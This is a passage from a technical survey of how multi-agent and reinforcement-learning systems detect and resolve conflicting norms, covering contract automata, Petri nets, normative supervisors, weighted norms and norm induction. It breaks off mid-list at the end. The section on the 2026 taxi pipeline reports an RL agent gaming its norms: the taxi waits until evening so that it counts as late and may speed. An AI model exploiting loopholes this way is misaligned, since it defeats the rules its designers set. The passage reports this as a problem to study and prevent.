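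A price also differs from an obligation in what happens after a breach. Someone who has paid a price owes nothing more, whereas someone who breaks a promise may have to give a warning, an apology or compensation. Hatschka and colleagues and Engesser and Ciabattoni can both represent such follow-up duties. Engesser and Ciabattoni point out that breaking both the original duty and the follow-up always carries a higher penalty than breaking the original alone. So if the research agent withholds the data and has a duty to tell the non-profit, it still has a reason to tell them. It may also have to justify its choice. In *Normative Practical Reasoning via Argumentation and Dialogue*, Shams, De Vos and colleagues propose a method for an agent to explain why it acted as it did.

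## Whether conflicts can be removed before the agents run

If designers found and removed every conflict between norms, an agent would never have to choose which norm to break. Some researchers try to do this by checking the norms at design time, before the agents run. Others consider it unrealistic in an open system, where agents come and go and take on new obligations as they act, so they have the system deal with conflicts at run time, as they arise.

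An early warning is more useful because the research agent can still decline the free service. But a check in advance covers only the norms that exist at that point and may take too long to be practical.

### Following a contract through every possible run

In *Automatic Conflict Detection on Contracts*, Fenech, Pace and Schneider analyse contracts written in CL, a formal language that can express conditions, sequences, choices and simultaneous actions, as well as reparations, such as a fine for breaking a clause. Their program turns a contract into an automaton, which is a set of states connected by possible moves. Each state represents what the contract still requires after the moves made so far.

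Suppose we combine the research agent's two contracts into one. The agent must never publish, and whenever it sends data for analysis, it must publish at the next step. The program works as follows:

1. It starts from a state that contains the whole contract.
2. For every combination of actions the agent could perform at once, it works out what the contract would then require. If the agent sends the data, it must publish next, and the ban on publishing still applies.
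3. If two moves leave the same requirements, the program connects them to the same state. This keeps the number of states finite.
4. A move that breaks a clause with no reparation leads to a special violation state.
5. The program labels each state with the norms in force there and searches the reachable states for labels that clash.

Once the agent has sent the data, it breaks the ban if it publishes and the duty if it does anything else, so every move leads to the violation state. The program reports the conflict and the run that leads to it, here the single action of sending the data. The agent can avoid the conflict by not sending the data.

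Fenech and colleagues tried the method on a ten-clause contract between an airline and its ground crew. The crew must issue a boarding card to any customer whose details are correct once the check-in desk has opened, but must not issue any after it has closed. The program found that these clauses conflict if the desk closes just as a customer's details prove correct. Declaring the two events mutually exclusive removes that case, but a customer could still turn up after closing time, so the researchers also reworded the duty so that it ends when the desk closes. They concluded that people have to choose such repairs, because a program could generate many and most would make no sense in an airport.

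The method provably finds a conflict exactly when the contract contains one, but the proof relies on the method's definition of a conflict, which is too broad for contracts that offer choices. For example, an agent that must do b or c and must not do b can comply by doing c, yet the definition counts these two requirements as a conflict.

The method also takes a lot of time and memory. *CLAN*, by Fenech, Pace and Schneider, describes the tool that carries out the analysis. On one large contract, the tool produced 64,000 states, used about 700 MB of memory and took around 94 minutes. The size of the automaton grows exponentially with the number of actions because the tool must account for every combination that could happen at once. Two actions give three combinations, and 20 give 1,048,575.

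In *A Framework for Conflict Analysis of Normative Texts*, Angelov, Camilleri and Schneider present a prototype that lets drafters write contracts in a restricted form of English instead of CL. It translates the contracts into CL and passes them to CLAN.

Later work models the behaviour of the parties as well as the contract. In *Contract Automata*, Azzopardi, Pace and colleagues (2016) treat a permission as requiring the other party to make the permitted action possible. In their example, a bank's customer may transfer money whenever he is logged in, but after a suspicious login attempt he must not do so until the bank has cleared it. If he logs in just as the bank detects such an attempt, the contract both permits and forbids transfers.

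Azzopardi and colleagues call a party "breach-incapable" if nothing it can do in any reachable state would violate the contract. This comes close to guaranteeing that no agent will ever be trapped, but proving it requires a model of how each party behaves. The designer of an open system rarely has one, because other people build the agents.

### Imagining a situation in which both norms apply

Santos and colleagues report that OWL-POLAR can identify in advance the contexts in which two norms could conflict, without following every run. It does this by testing whether an ontology is consistent. The program describes a hypothetical situation in which both norms are active and apply to the same agent and action. A general-purpose reasoner, Pellet, checks whether that situation could exist, given everything the ontology contains about the domain. If it could, the norms may later conflict.

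For example, suppose the funder forbids the publication of data that identify patients, and the non-profit requires the publication of anonymised data. A program that compared only the actions would find "publish" in both norms and report a conflict. If the ontology states that anonymised data never identify anyone, no data can fall under both norms, so the norms cannot conflict. The same reasoning can also find idle norms, which either never become active or expire as soon as they become active.

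Since these tests take a lot of computation, Aphale and colleagues (2013) extended the approach by checking the most important activities first. According to Santos and colleagues, Aphale's program weights each activity by how often it occurs in the plans for a goal, the average cost of reaching the goal from there, and the probability that the agent will carry it out successfully. If the research agent's goal is to deliver its report, analysing the data occurs in every plan, so norms about analysis would probably be checked early.

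This is a sensible way to spend limited time, but it loses the guarantee for any activity that the program never reaches. The weights also leave out how much harm a conflict would do. An emergency shutdown might rank low because it occurs in few plans, although a conflict there could matter more than all the others. A designer could correct this by including the harm from a breach in the weight.

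### Norms that move between activities

In *Distributed Norm Management in Regulated Multi-Agent Systems*, Gaertner, Garcia-Camino and colleagues (2007) give the best-developed argument for handling conflicts at run time. They describe an online marketplace with six linked activities: registration, negotiation, contract, payment, delivery and exit. Each activity has its own norms, and what an agent does in one can create norms in another. For example, when a client pays, a rule creates an obligation in the delivery activity to hand over the goods.

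In their example, Jules owes Rod £400 for 350 kg of copper. Rod is the accountant in the payment activity and the warehouse manager in the delivery activity, where a norm forbids him to deliver anything to Jules. The conflict arises only when Jules pays, because the payment obliges Rod to deliver the copper.

Gaertner and colleagues translate the marketplace into a coloured Petri net to study whether a designer could rule out such cases. A Petri net consists of places, which hold tokens, and transitions. A transition can fire when its input places hold the right tokens, and it then puts new tokens in its output places. In a coloured net, each token carries data. Each activity's collection of norms becomes a place, each rule becomes a transition, and each norm or message becomes a token. Other nets represent what the agents might do and feed tokens into this one. A conflict occurs when one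 place holds a matching obligation and prohibition.

Checking a single snapshot of the net is easy, and so is following the norms from one activity to the next if no agent does anything new. Allowing for everything the agents could choose to do is hard. Ten agents with three possible moves each can act in 59,049 ways in one step, and in about 7 × 10²³ ways over five steps. Gaertner and colleagues identify this question with the reachability problem, which asks whether a net can ever get into a given state. They describe the problem as NP-complete and conclude that it can't be settled in advance in a reasonable time.

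The argument is incomplete. Translating the marketplace into a Petri net shows that checking it is no harder than checking Petri nets. Proving that it is as hard would require translating hard Petri nets into marketplaces, which the paper does not do. The conclusion is still plausible, because the model represents the agents' protocols as separate nets, and these protocols can be very complicated.

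For general Petri nets, deciding whether a conflict can arise is harder than any NP-complete problem. A conflict is a particular combination of tokens, and Richard Lipton and Charles Rackoff showed in the 1970s that finding out whether a net can ever hold a given combination can take an exponential amount of memory.

But these results concern the worst case. A marketplace in which norms only move forwards, from payment to delivery to exit, may be much easier to check than one with loops. Gaertner and colleagues planned to look for classes of nets, such as those without cycles, that designers could check in advance.

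### Resolving the conflict when it arises

The run-time algorithm in the same paper needs much less computation. When the obligation to deliver 350 kg of copper reaches the delivery activity, the program compares it with each norm there. It finds that the ban matches if the goods are copper and the quantity is 350, and attaches those values to the ban as an exception. Rod may now deliver that copper, but still must not deliver anything else to Jules. If the system later removes the obligation, it removes the exception too.

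The algorithm examines each existing norm once, so its running time grows in proportion to their number. It adds an exception to a ban for each conflict, so ten conflicts leave one ban with ten exceptions. This avoids the exponential splitting that can occur when a program curtails norms by negating constraints.

However, this speed depends on a crude policy. The published algorithm always narrows or deletes the prohibition, although its designers note that the same method could narrow obligations instead. It deletes any conflicting prohibition that has no variables, such as one forbidding Rod to deliver exactly 350 kg of copper to Jules by a stated time, and does not restore it when the obligation ends. The algorithm also acts late, because Jules has already paid by the time the conflict appears. If the prohibition enforced a trade sanction, the marketplace would have done better to stop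 him from paying.

Vasconcelos, García-Camino and colleagues (2011) develop the design further in *Distributed norm management for multi-agent systems*. They argue that a central register of norms would slow the whole system down, and would stop it entirely if the register failed. If each activity manages its own norms, the others can continue when one fails. The paper also assumes that agents may break norms and that nobody can inspect their internal workings, so there would be little basis for forecasting their behaviour.

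### What the complexity results mean

The reported results concern different questions, which partly explains why the two sides seem to disagree about how hard detection is:

| Question | Reported complexity | In plain words |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a conflict in this snapshot of the marketplace? | Polynomial | The time grows moderately as the system gets larger |
| Will one arise as norms pass between activities, if no agent acts? | Polynomial | As above |
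| Could the agents' actions ever lead to one? | NP-complete | No known method is quick in every case |
| Is an ontology in the language OWL DL consistent? | NEXPTIME-complete | No method can ever be quick in every case |
| Does adding this norm at run time cause a conflict? | Linear | Twice as many norms take twice as long |

The hardness results rule out, or make very unlikely, a program that is guaranteed to be quick on every possible set of norms. A program may still be quick on a particular set, and reasoners such as Pellet can be quick on ordinary ontologies.

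The easy results have limits too. The linear algorithm looks only for two norms that clash, and only within one activity.

### Conflicts among three or more norms

Suppose an agent must do a or b, must not do a, and must not do b. For instance, a funder might require it to deposit its data in archive a or archive b, while a university's security rules forbid a and a hospital's privacy rules forbid b.

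| What the agent does | Must do a or b | Must not do a | Must not do b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only a | Complies | Violates | Complies |
| Only b | Complies | Complies | Violates |
| Both | Complies | Violates | Violates |
| Neither | Violates | Complies | Complies |

The agent can comply with any two of these norms but not with all three. A correct pairwise check, the only kind in Santos and colleagues' survey, would therefore approve the collection. (The definition Fenech and colleagues use would report a conflict here, but only because it also does so when b is still open to the agent.)

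Silvestre, da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *A Platform for Detection and Resolution of Conflicts among Multiple Norms*, present a program called MuNoCC that looks for such cases. In their example, an agent must wear a red shirt, must not wear red trousers, and must wear a shirt and trousers of the same colour. The program takes three steps:

1. It sorts the norms into groups that share a context, an addressee and an action, and compares norms only within a group.
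2. It makes a copy of each norm as a permission. The duty to wear a red shirt becomes permission to wear a red shirt, and the ban on red trousers becomes permission to wear trousers of any other colour.
3. It checks whether some situation satisfies all the permissions, first for each pair, then for each set of three, and so on up to the whole group.

No outfit satisfies all three norms, so the program reports a conflict. Step 2 can cause false alarms, though. A duty to wear a red shirt and a permission to wear a blue one have no colour in common, but an agent can comply with both by wearing red.

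Sorting the norms into groups matters because the number of sets roughly doubles with each added norm, and a group of 30 norms has more than a billion sets. In an earlier test, the checker needed about half a second for 14 norms when the largest group contained five, and nearly eight minutes when all 14 were in one group.

In a scenario with 40 hand-written norms, the program found 625 conflicts. Of these, 510 were among the 13 norms that specified both an object and its attributes. Thirteen norms form only 78 pairs, so at least 432 of the 510 conflicts involved three or more norms. The total probably overstates the problem, because any larger set that contains a conflicting set also conflicts. Silvestre and colleagues could remove all the conflicts among several norms by deleting only five norms.

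They tried six ways of removing the conflicts, three that delete norms and three that change the periods in which norms are active. Each took between five and seven seconds and left no conflicts. Two of the six repeatedly pick the norm involved in the most conflicts, and all six handle the remaining pairs this way. The number of conflicts is a poor guide to which norm should yield, because a broad ban that protects patients may clash with many narrow duties and would then be among the first picked.

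The sorting also makes the program miss some conflicts. It could find the archive conflict if the designer wrote "deposit" as one action with the archive as an attribute, but if depositing in archive a and depositing in archive b are separate actions, the program puts the bans in different groups and never compares them. It would also miss the case of four children who must all enter a shop that admits three, because each child's errand has a different addressee. Silvestre and colleagues leave indirect conflicts for later work.

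Testing every set of norms is unnecessary. If an agent can comply with all the norms at once, it can comply with any selection of them, so one test of the whole collection can rule out every conflict. If that test fails, the program can try leaving out each norm in turn, discarding it if the rest still conflict. The remaining norms conflict, but removing any one of them would resolve that conflict. For 1,000 norms this takes at most 1,001 tests, compared with 166,167,000 for the sets of three alone. Each test may be hard in the worst case, but general-purpose solvers handle many such problems well.

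This shortcut works for norms that are in force at the same moment. To cover a whole contract, a program could apply it to each state of the automaton that Fenech and colleagues build, and check whether the agent has any move that breaks no clause. That would find the conflict about archives without reporting one when an archive is still open. The program would have to count a move that leads to a fine as a breach, because every breach in the airline contract leads to a fine rather than straight to the violation state. A search for dead ends alone would therefore miss the conflict over boarding cards.

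### How much checking is worth doing in advance

The complexity results do not show how often conflicts occur in practice or how serious their consequences are, so they cannot answer this question. The tests do not show these things either, because their examples, an airline contract with ten clauses and 40 invented norms about clothing, are too small and artificial.

A better test would use the records of a marketplace that has run for a year. Researchers could count the conflicts that agents met, then run a design-time checker on the norms as they stood at the start to see how many of those conflicts it would have found. They would also need to count its warnings about situations that never arose, because somebody has to read each warning and perhaps negotiate an amendment. Finally, they would have to estimate the harm caused by conflicts found only at run time, especially where an agent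 had already done something it could not undo, such as paying.

The results would probably differ between systems. An analysis that takes 94 minutes is practical for a contract that will govern an airport for years, but too slow for agents that sign a new contract every few seconds. If most conflicts were already in the original rulebook, a thorough check before launch would be worthwhile. If most came from contracts that agents signed later, as the research agent's did, a quick check at each signing would be better, while the agent can still refuse.

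## Whether agents trained by reinforcement learning can use explicit norms

All the methods described so far start from a written norm, which an agent trained by reinforcement learning usually doesn't have. The agent learns by trial and error, receiving a numerical reward after each action, and ends up with a policy that maps each situation to an action. In Q-learning, a common method, the agent estimates Q(s, a) for each state s and action a. Q(s, a) is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s, with later rewards counting for less. The agent then takes the action with the highest estimate.

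Designers can penalise an agent trained by reinforcement learning whenever it publishes confidential data, which lowers some of the values in its learned table. But no entry in the table represents the prohibition F publish(D), so a program cannot unify that norm with another agent's norms or rank it against them. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, object to reward-based methods for this reason, and add that an agent needs explicit norms to justify its behaviour when people blame it.

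When two agents have learned different conventions, the conflict shows only in how they behave when they meet. Suppose the robots in one warehouse have learned to pass each other on the left, and those in another on the right. If the owner merges the two fleets, robots will block each other in the aisles. If they have also learned to punish bad driving by refusing to give way, each fleet will punish the other for following a different convention. The engineers will see slower deliveries, but they won't be able to look up a rule about passing in either policy.

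Designers can supply the missing norms from outside or try to infer them from behaviour.

### Checking each action with a theorem prover

Neufeld, Bartocci, Ciabattoni and Governatori (2021), in *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, put a separate program between the policy and the world. The supervisor does the following at each step:

1. It translates the current state into facts, such as "a scared blue ghost is in the next cell".
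2. It adds the norms, written as defeasible rules, and a ranking that settles conflicts between them.
3. It adds the constraint that the agent can take only one action at a time, so an obligation to take one action forbids all the others.
4. A theorem prover called SPINdle works out which actions are forbidden. In this logic, the time it takes grows in proportion to the size of the theory.
5. The supervisor removes the forbidden actions, and the agent takes the best of those that remain. If every action is forbidden, the supervisor scores them by how much of the normative system each one violates and recommends the least bad.

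In the arcade game Pac-Man, the player eats food pellets while avoiding ghosts. After eating a power pellet, Pac-Man can also eat the ghosts for extra points. Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, gives Pac-Man a duty to be benevolent and adds the rules that eating a person counts as not being benevolent and that eating a blue ghost counts as eating a person. From these, the prover can derive that Pac-Man must not move into a cell with a scared blue ghost.

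The supervisor's weakness is that it intervenes only when a violation is one action away. In Neufeld's example, a self-driving car is on a road that runs through private property. The supervisor stops the car at the boundary, so it has to turn back, although it could have taken a legal route from the start.

### Using the prover during training

Neufeld therefore also uses the prover to train the agent. Whenever the prover can show that the agent's action was forbidden, the agent receives a penalty. The agent keeps two sets of estimates, one for the game score and one for violations. It can choose actions by a weighted sum of the two, or it can use the score only to choose among the actions with the best violation estimates.

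Neufeld tested these methods on a 5 × 3 grid with one ghost, training each agent for 9,000 games and testing it on 1,000. The two ways of combining the estimates produced the same policy:

| Training | Supervisor during the test | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | No | 68.5% | 442 | 0.851 |
| Score and violations | No | 82.0% | 434 | 0.142 |
| Score only | Yes | 46.6% | 25 | 0 |
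| Score and violations | Yes | 86.3% | 448 | 0.001 |

The supervisor severely hurts the performance of an agent that has learned to rely on eating ghosts. Training with penalties avoids that problem, but Pac-Man still eats a ghost in about one game out of seven. Combining the supervisor with penalty training gives the best results on every measure except the number of ghosts eaten, which is one in 1,000 games.

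Neufeld proves that the size of the penalty does not affect which policies count as compliant, since doubling the penalty just doubles every estimate of future violations. But if the agent adds this estimate to its estimate of future reward, somebody still has to choose the weight on violations, and a penalty of 1 with a weight of 500 has the same effect as a penalty of 500 with a weight of 1. Making the agent minimise violations before it considers reward avoids this choice, but can stop it from acting. In a larger maze with two ghosts, where the agent had to estimate values from a few features of the state, Pac-Man stayed at his starting position because he could never break the norm there.

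Neufeld acknowledges that the method is weakest at handling conflicts. When two norms conflict and one outranks the other, an agent that follows the stronger norm gets no penalty for breaking the weaker. That is reasonable for a parent who speeds to get a dying child to hospital, but not for an agent that got itself into the conflict. If the rules rank later contracts above earlier ones, for example, the research agent could accept the free service and publish the funder's data without penalty, so training would give it no reason to decline the service. Neufeld suggests graded penalties as a remedy but has not tested them.

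Duties that apply after a breach cause a similar problem. Suppose an agent must deliver a report now, and must apologise if it does not. Because it can take only one action at a time, the duty to deliver forbids both apologising and doing nothing. The agent gets the same penalty for either, so it has no incentive to apologise.

### Weighted norms in a Markov decision process

Kasenberg and Scheutz deal with conflicts more directly. They use the standard model behind reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions and the probability that an action in one state leads to another state. They give each norm a weight and write it in linear temporal logic, which can express conditions such as "always" and "until".

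At every step, the agent chooses an ordinary action and decides whether to keep or suspend each norm. Suspending a norm adds a penalty equal to the norm's weight, multiplied by 0.99 for each step into the future. The program looks for the policy with the lowest expected total penalty, so the agent suspends the least important norms for the shortest possible time.

Their example is a vacuum-cleaning robot that must keep the rooms clean (weight 1), avoid damage to itself (200), prevent injury to humans (40,000) and not interrupt people who are talking (5). It faces three conflicts:

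| Situation | Cost of leaving the mess | Cost of vacuuming it | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| A puddle that would damage the robot will dry up in three steps | 1 + 0.99 + 0.98 = 2.97 | 200 | Waits |
| A human may walk into broken glass, with probability 0.125 per step | At least 1 + 0.125 × 40,000 = 5,001 | 200 | Vacuums up the glass and damages itself |
| The robot can warn the human, who is probably still on the phone | 3.96 for interrupting + 100 for never cleaning up = 103.96 | 200 | Interrupts the call and leaves the glass |

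These choices look sensible, but the last one depends on the discount. A room that stays dirty forever incurs a total penalty of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. If the designer had used 0.999 instead, the penalty would be 1,000, and the robot would damage itself to clean up the glass, even though clean floors would be no more important. Kasenberg and Scheutz themselves call discounting future wrongs debatable.

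The method also does not scale to large sets of norms. With ten norms, every ordinary action comes in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 versions, one for each combination of norms kept and suspended. It requires all the transition probabilities in advance, and designers seldom know them. Neufeld adds that temporal logic suits simple safety constraints better than law, where permissions make exceptions to prohibitions and some rules only define terms.

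### Building the rules into a neural network

In *Learning and Reasoning about Norms Using Neural-Symbolic Systems*, Guido Boella and colleagues (2012) instead translate a set of rules into a neural network whose initial weights reproduce the rules' conclusions. When one rule has priority over another, the translation makes the weaker rule apply only if the stronger one does not. The network can then learn from further examples. They tried this on the rules of RoboCup, a robot football competition, including rules about what to do after breaking a rule.

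Encoding norms in a neural network's initial weights gives a learner a head start when its designers know only some of the norms. However, training changes the weights, so the original rules may no longer describe the trained network. Anyone who wants to check it for conflicts must first extract its rules again.

### Loopholes in the 2026 pipeline

The architecture in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* keeps the norms outside the network and uses stakeholders' arguments to decide when they apply. After each action, a judging program builds a graph for each norm, containing the stakeholders' arguments for and against exceptions to it. For example, a norm might forbid drivers to stop on the road. A taxi company argues that taxis are an exception, and the police reply that the exception does not hold if there is a parking space nearby. If the ban still applies given these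 arguments and the taxi has stopped, the agent receives a violation signal. Like one of Neufeld's agents, it minimises violations first and then maximises its reward.

The judge reports each violation but does not resolve conflicts between norms. The agent learns to keep the total number of violations low. Designers can weight or rank the norms if some matter more than others.

The tests used a taxi on a 10 × 10 grid, with three norms and two stakeholders. After two million training steps, which took about ten minutes, the taxi scored 77 out of a possible 79 and had learned to avoid violations. In another version, waiting carried no penalty until the passenger was on board. The taxi reached the maximum score of 140.5 without committing a violation, but it did so by waiting until evening to pick anyone up. A taxi with a passenger in the evening counted as late, and late taxis were allowed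 to speed.

"Norm avoidance", as the thesis calls it, is when an agent brings about an exception to a norm in order to escape the norm. For example, some people adopted dogs during the Covid-19 lockdowns so that they could go out for walks. To prevent norm avoidance, the thesis proposes that the agent also learn whether its own actions caused the exception. An agent is responsible for an exception if it chose an action that made the exception more likely than an available alternative would have. The agent then tries not to take advantage of exceptions for which it is responsible.

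In six small test cases, an agent that only maximised reward behaved correctly in one. Three versions of the remedy succeeded in four, five and six cases respectively. This is weak evidence, because each case has only a few states and no chance events, and the thesis defines which behaviour is correct. But the problem is real and affects any system that resolves conflicts by ranking. If signing a later contract lets an agent escape a ban, a learner that tries millions of actions is likely to discover this.

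### Inferring the norms from behaviour

If nobody can supply the norms, a program may be able to recover them from what other agents do. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* reports that Kasenberg and Scheutz start from norms in temporal logic and a set of demonstrations, then look for the weights that bring the best norm-compliant behaviour as close as possible to what the demonstrators did.

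Demonstrations can reveal the relative weights of two norms only when the norms conflict. If a person vacuums up broken glass even though it damages the vacuum, we learn that they consider avoiding injury more important than avoiding damage. But a weight of 10,000 for injury would explain this choice as well as 40,000 does, and if no glass ever breaks in the demonstrations, we can't learn from them which norm matters more.

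An agent that learns norms by observing others may also mistake convenience for duty. The thesis points out, in discussing another method, that people who take the lift to the tenth floor are not obeying a norm against stairs. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024) offers a good solution. Its learner assumes that others pursue their own interests, and treats behaviour that self-interest does not explain as evidence of a norm. It also assumes that everyone shares the same norms, so it can combine its observations of different agents.

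The learner updates its belief in each candidate norm by Bayes' rule:

P(norm | action) ∝ P(action | norm) × P(norm)

Suppose the learner gives a 5% chance to a norm against taking apples from other agents' land, and then sees an agent walk around such an apple. If the agent would do this with probability 0.9 when the norm exists and 0.3 when it does not, each such observation triples the odds that the norm exists, which start at 1 to 19. After five observations the odds are 243 to 19, a probability of 93%. After six they are 729 to 19, or 97%, which passes the 95% threshold that Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan set for adopting a norm.

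The test environment has apple orchards, a river that needs cleaning, and three roles. One learner watched three experienced agents for 300 steps and considered 68 possible norms, five of which the experienced agents followed. On average, it adopted 83% of those five, and it needed orders of magnitude less experience than methods that learn from punishment alone. But only 32% of the norms it adopted were among the five, so it adopted roughly nine false norms along with four real ones.

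Some of the false norms described situations that never came up. Agents kept cleaning the river, so it was seldom very dirty, and the learner concluded that nobody was allowed to move when it was more than 55% dirty. Other false norms overlapped with real ones, because the program judged each candidate separately, without accounting for whether one norm already explained the evidence for another. Language models have a related problem. Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Room*, found that they copy a community's unenforced habits along with its enforced norm.

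Only six of the 78 pairs among these thirteen norms consist of two real norms. A conflict detector run on this learner's output would therefore spend most of its time on pairs that include at least one false norm, meaning one that nobody holds.

An agent that learns norms from behaviour can see how a community resolves real conflicts between them, but it tends to miss the conflicts themselves. The learner had only 40% confidence in one real norm, a farmer's duty to pay the cleaner, because the farmer had to chase the cleaner around the map and often failed. It took the failures as evidence that there was no duty. Similarly, if two norms regularly clashed, members of the community would have to keep breaking one of them, and a newcomer would conclude that this norm does not exist.

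*Multi-Agent Norm Perception and Induction in Distributed Healthcare* (2024) applies norm induction to medicine and expresses candidate norms such as "doctors must use the top three diagnostic tests" in predicate logic. Helped by some external regulation, its agents came to believe more strongly in the core clinical protocols than in the other norms.

A harder test, *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026), places a newcomer in a simulated café, shop or similar setting whose members enforce one hidden norm, such as a rule about which door to leave by. NormGym's 50 norms are deliberately arbitrary, so the newcomer cannot guess them from general knowledge. Anyone who breaks the norm gets a visible red cross. The newcomer succeeds if it completes its task without breaking the norm.

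Q-learning agents, with a separate network trained for each norm for a million steps, succeeded in 8.0% or 12.7% of tests on a familiar layout, depending on the type of network, and in 2.0% on a new one. The tasks themselves were easy, since one of the two network types completed all of them when there were no penalties. The best of seven language models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, succeeded in 55.3% of tests after watching and taking part for 200 steps. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 44.0%, but in 90.7% when told the norm.

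That last comparison is the best evidence here for giving agents explicit norms, because the same model did twice as well on the same tasks when given the rule. The language models also learned little from what they observed. GPT-5.6 Sol once inferred that no agent was allowed to move within six cells of an agent from another group. Other agents made 173 such moves without punishment, but the model revised its inference only after it was penalised itself. A small model trained on some of the norms improved from 0% to 13.7% on related norms it had not seen, but still learned almost nothing from watching others.

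Each community in this test has only one norm. Inferring two norms and recognizing that they conflict would be even harder for an agent.

### When a conflict is only probable

An inferred norm comes with a probability, so a conflict between two inferred norms has one too. Suppose the research agent has never seen either contract. From watching users of the free service, it concludes with probability 0.8 that they must publish their data. From watching people with grants from the funder, it concludes with probability 0.7 that they must not. If the two judgements are independent, there are four possibilities:

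| | Ban exists (0.7) | No ban (0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Duty exists (0.8) | 0.56: conflict | 0.24: publish |
| No duty (0.2) | 0.14: withhold | 0.06: do either |

A detector that outputs only yes or no has to round these probabilities. If it accepts any norm with a probability above 0.5, it reports a conflict and is wrong 44% of the time. With Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's threshold of 0.95, it accepts neither norm and reports no conflict, although a conflict is more likely than not.

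The agent can do better by keeping the probabilities. Suppose the penalty is 4 for breaking the duty and 9 for breaking the ban, as in the earlier comparison. Publishing then has an expected penalty of 0.7 × 9 = 6.3 and withholding has an expected penalty of 0.8 × 4 = 3.2, so the agent should withhold the data.

The agent may do better still by asking the funder whether there is a ban. If there is none, it can publish without loss. If there is one, it withholds the data, with an expected loss of 3.2. The overall expected loss falls to 0.7 × 3.2 = 2.24, so asking is worthwhile if it adds a loss of less than 0.96. The remaining 2.24 is the probability of a real conflict times the loss from the less serious breach (0.56 × 4). Only a change to one of the norms can reduce it, because it remains even when the agent has full information.

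The calculation assumes the two norms are independent, which is plausible here because the agent watched two different groups. If it had inferred both norms from the same group, the probability of a conflict could be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.7. A learner like Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's, which evaluates each norm separately, would still give 0.56.

### Whether the explicit layer is worth having

The strongest practical argument for explicit norms is that people can change them without retraining the agent. One good test is Neufeld's larger maze, which has a blue ghost and an orange one. Neufeld added a norm that permits Pac-Man to eat the blue one. An agent trained only on the score, with the supervisor in place, ate 0.831 blue ghosts per game and no orange ones. The agent that had learned from penalties still avoided both, even though its training included the new permission, because its estimates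 used only the number of ghosts nearby and not their colour. After Neufeld added colour to the features, it ate 0.813 blue ghosts per game and 0.020 orange ones.

The benefit of explicit norms depends on where they are applied. In the taxi system, they affect the agent mainly through training. An operator can switch a norm on or off after training, and the taxi adapted when the researchers did this at random, but adding a new norm requires retraining the agent. The supervisor checks every action as it happens, so a new rule takes effect immediately.

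Explicit norms are also easier to inspect. The thesis suggests that after an accident, investigators could reconnect the stakeholders' arguments and work out which norms applied at the time. This would show whether the taxi broke a norm, but not why the policy chose the action, because that choice is still based on two columns of numbers.

With explicit norms, two organisations could also run the conflict tests described earlier on their supervisors' rules before their agents meet. This would catch a clash between stated policies on publishing data, but it would not help with the warehouse robots, because they learned in training which side to pass on and nobody wrote that convention into either set of rules.

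The main argument against relying on explicit norms is that the prover reasons from labels, which may not match the world. If a camera misses a cyclist, the supervisor can prove that turning right is legal. Such errors can occur even in a simple game. On the small grid, the best-performing Pac-Man agent ate one ghost, which it ran into just as it ate the power pellet. The ghost was not yet scared when the supervisor checked the move, so the rule against eating it did not apply. Training on the prover's verdicts does not remove such errors, since the agent learns from the same labels.

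Vague norms are harder to fix than faulty labels. A rule that permits turning right at a red light when it is safe can't be applied until somebody defines "safe". Neufeld suggests a rule that moving within a metre of another object counts as unsafe. Under that definition alone, a car could pass a child at 1.1 metres at any speed without the prover detecting a violation. Pac-Man's duty of benevolence is even narrower, since it forbids only eating people.

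Reward-based training has the same difficulty, because the designer still has to decide which actions to penalise. The child's parents can at least read an explicit definition and object to it. So the supervisor is a sensible safeguard where the relevant facts, such as payments, licences and access rights, are already in a database. A proof of compliance should count for much less on a public road, where the facts come from cameras and the norms contain words like "safe".

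## How language-model agents handle conflicting norms

A research agent built on a language model could read both of its contracts directly. Nobody would have to translate the funder's ban into formal notation or explain that "release" means the same as "publish", because the model has learned such connections from its training text. This removes two of the main burdens of the classic methods, but it also removes the program that compares the norms. The contracts are only text in the model's input, so the model is not guaranteed to notice the conflict or to resolve it consistently.

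Such an agent also has norms from training that nobody can read. Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, contrast language models with older systems that stored knowledge in a database, where a developer could add a fact and the system would revise what it held. If a user tells a language model that Google has a new chief executive, the model can use this for the rest of the conversation, but its weights, the numbers set in training, stay the same. An operator can likewise put the funder's ban in the input, but cannot look up whether training gave the model a habit that conflicts with the ban.

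### Finding conflicts in contracts and policies

Programs searched ordinary prose for conflicts between norms before today's language models existed. *Detecting Logical Relation In Contract Clauses* (2021) describes a 2017 method by João Paulo Aires and colleagues that finds the sentences that state norms and extracts the party, the modality and the action from each. The method then compares the norms in pairs, much as the unification test does.

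Aires, Granada and colleagues (2019), in *Classifying Norm Conflicts using Learned Semantic Representations*, replaced the extraction with machine learning. Their program turns each norm into a list of numbers by averaging the numbers for its words, and a classifier learns to sort pairs of norms into four types of conflict:

- The two norms have the same wording except for the modal verb, such as "may" in one and "shall not" in the other.
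- The modalities clash but the sentences have different structures.
- The modality is the same but the details differ, as when one clause sets a deadline of 1 May for a prototype and another sets 12 June.
- A condition in one norm clashes with the other. For example, one clause requires a facility to meet legal standards, and another requires this only if the parties have agreed to it.

A company that delivers by 1 May meets both deadlines, so they do not conflict in the sense used so far. Averaging also loses word order, so "the buyer shall pay the seller" and "the seller shall pay the buyer" have the same average.

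Aires and colleagues had 228 pairs of conflicting norms and 11,329 pairs without a conflict. Volunteers made many of the conflicting pairs by copying a norm from a real contract and editing it. The researchers tested the classifier on equal numbers of conflicting and non-conflicting pairs, which makes the task look easier than it is. On the whole collection, a classifier that is right about 90% of the pairs of either kind would find about 205 conflicts and raise about 1,133 false alarms.

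Sami, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *CLASH*, use language models to search whole collections of policies. They count two clauses as contradictory only if some situation falls under both and no course of action satisfies both, which rules out cases like the prototype. Their program works in four steps:

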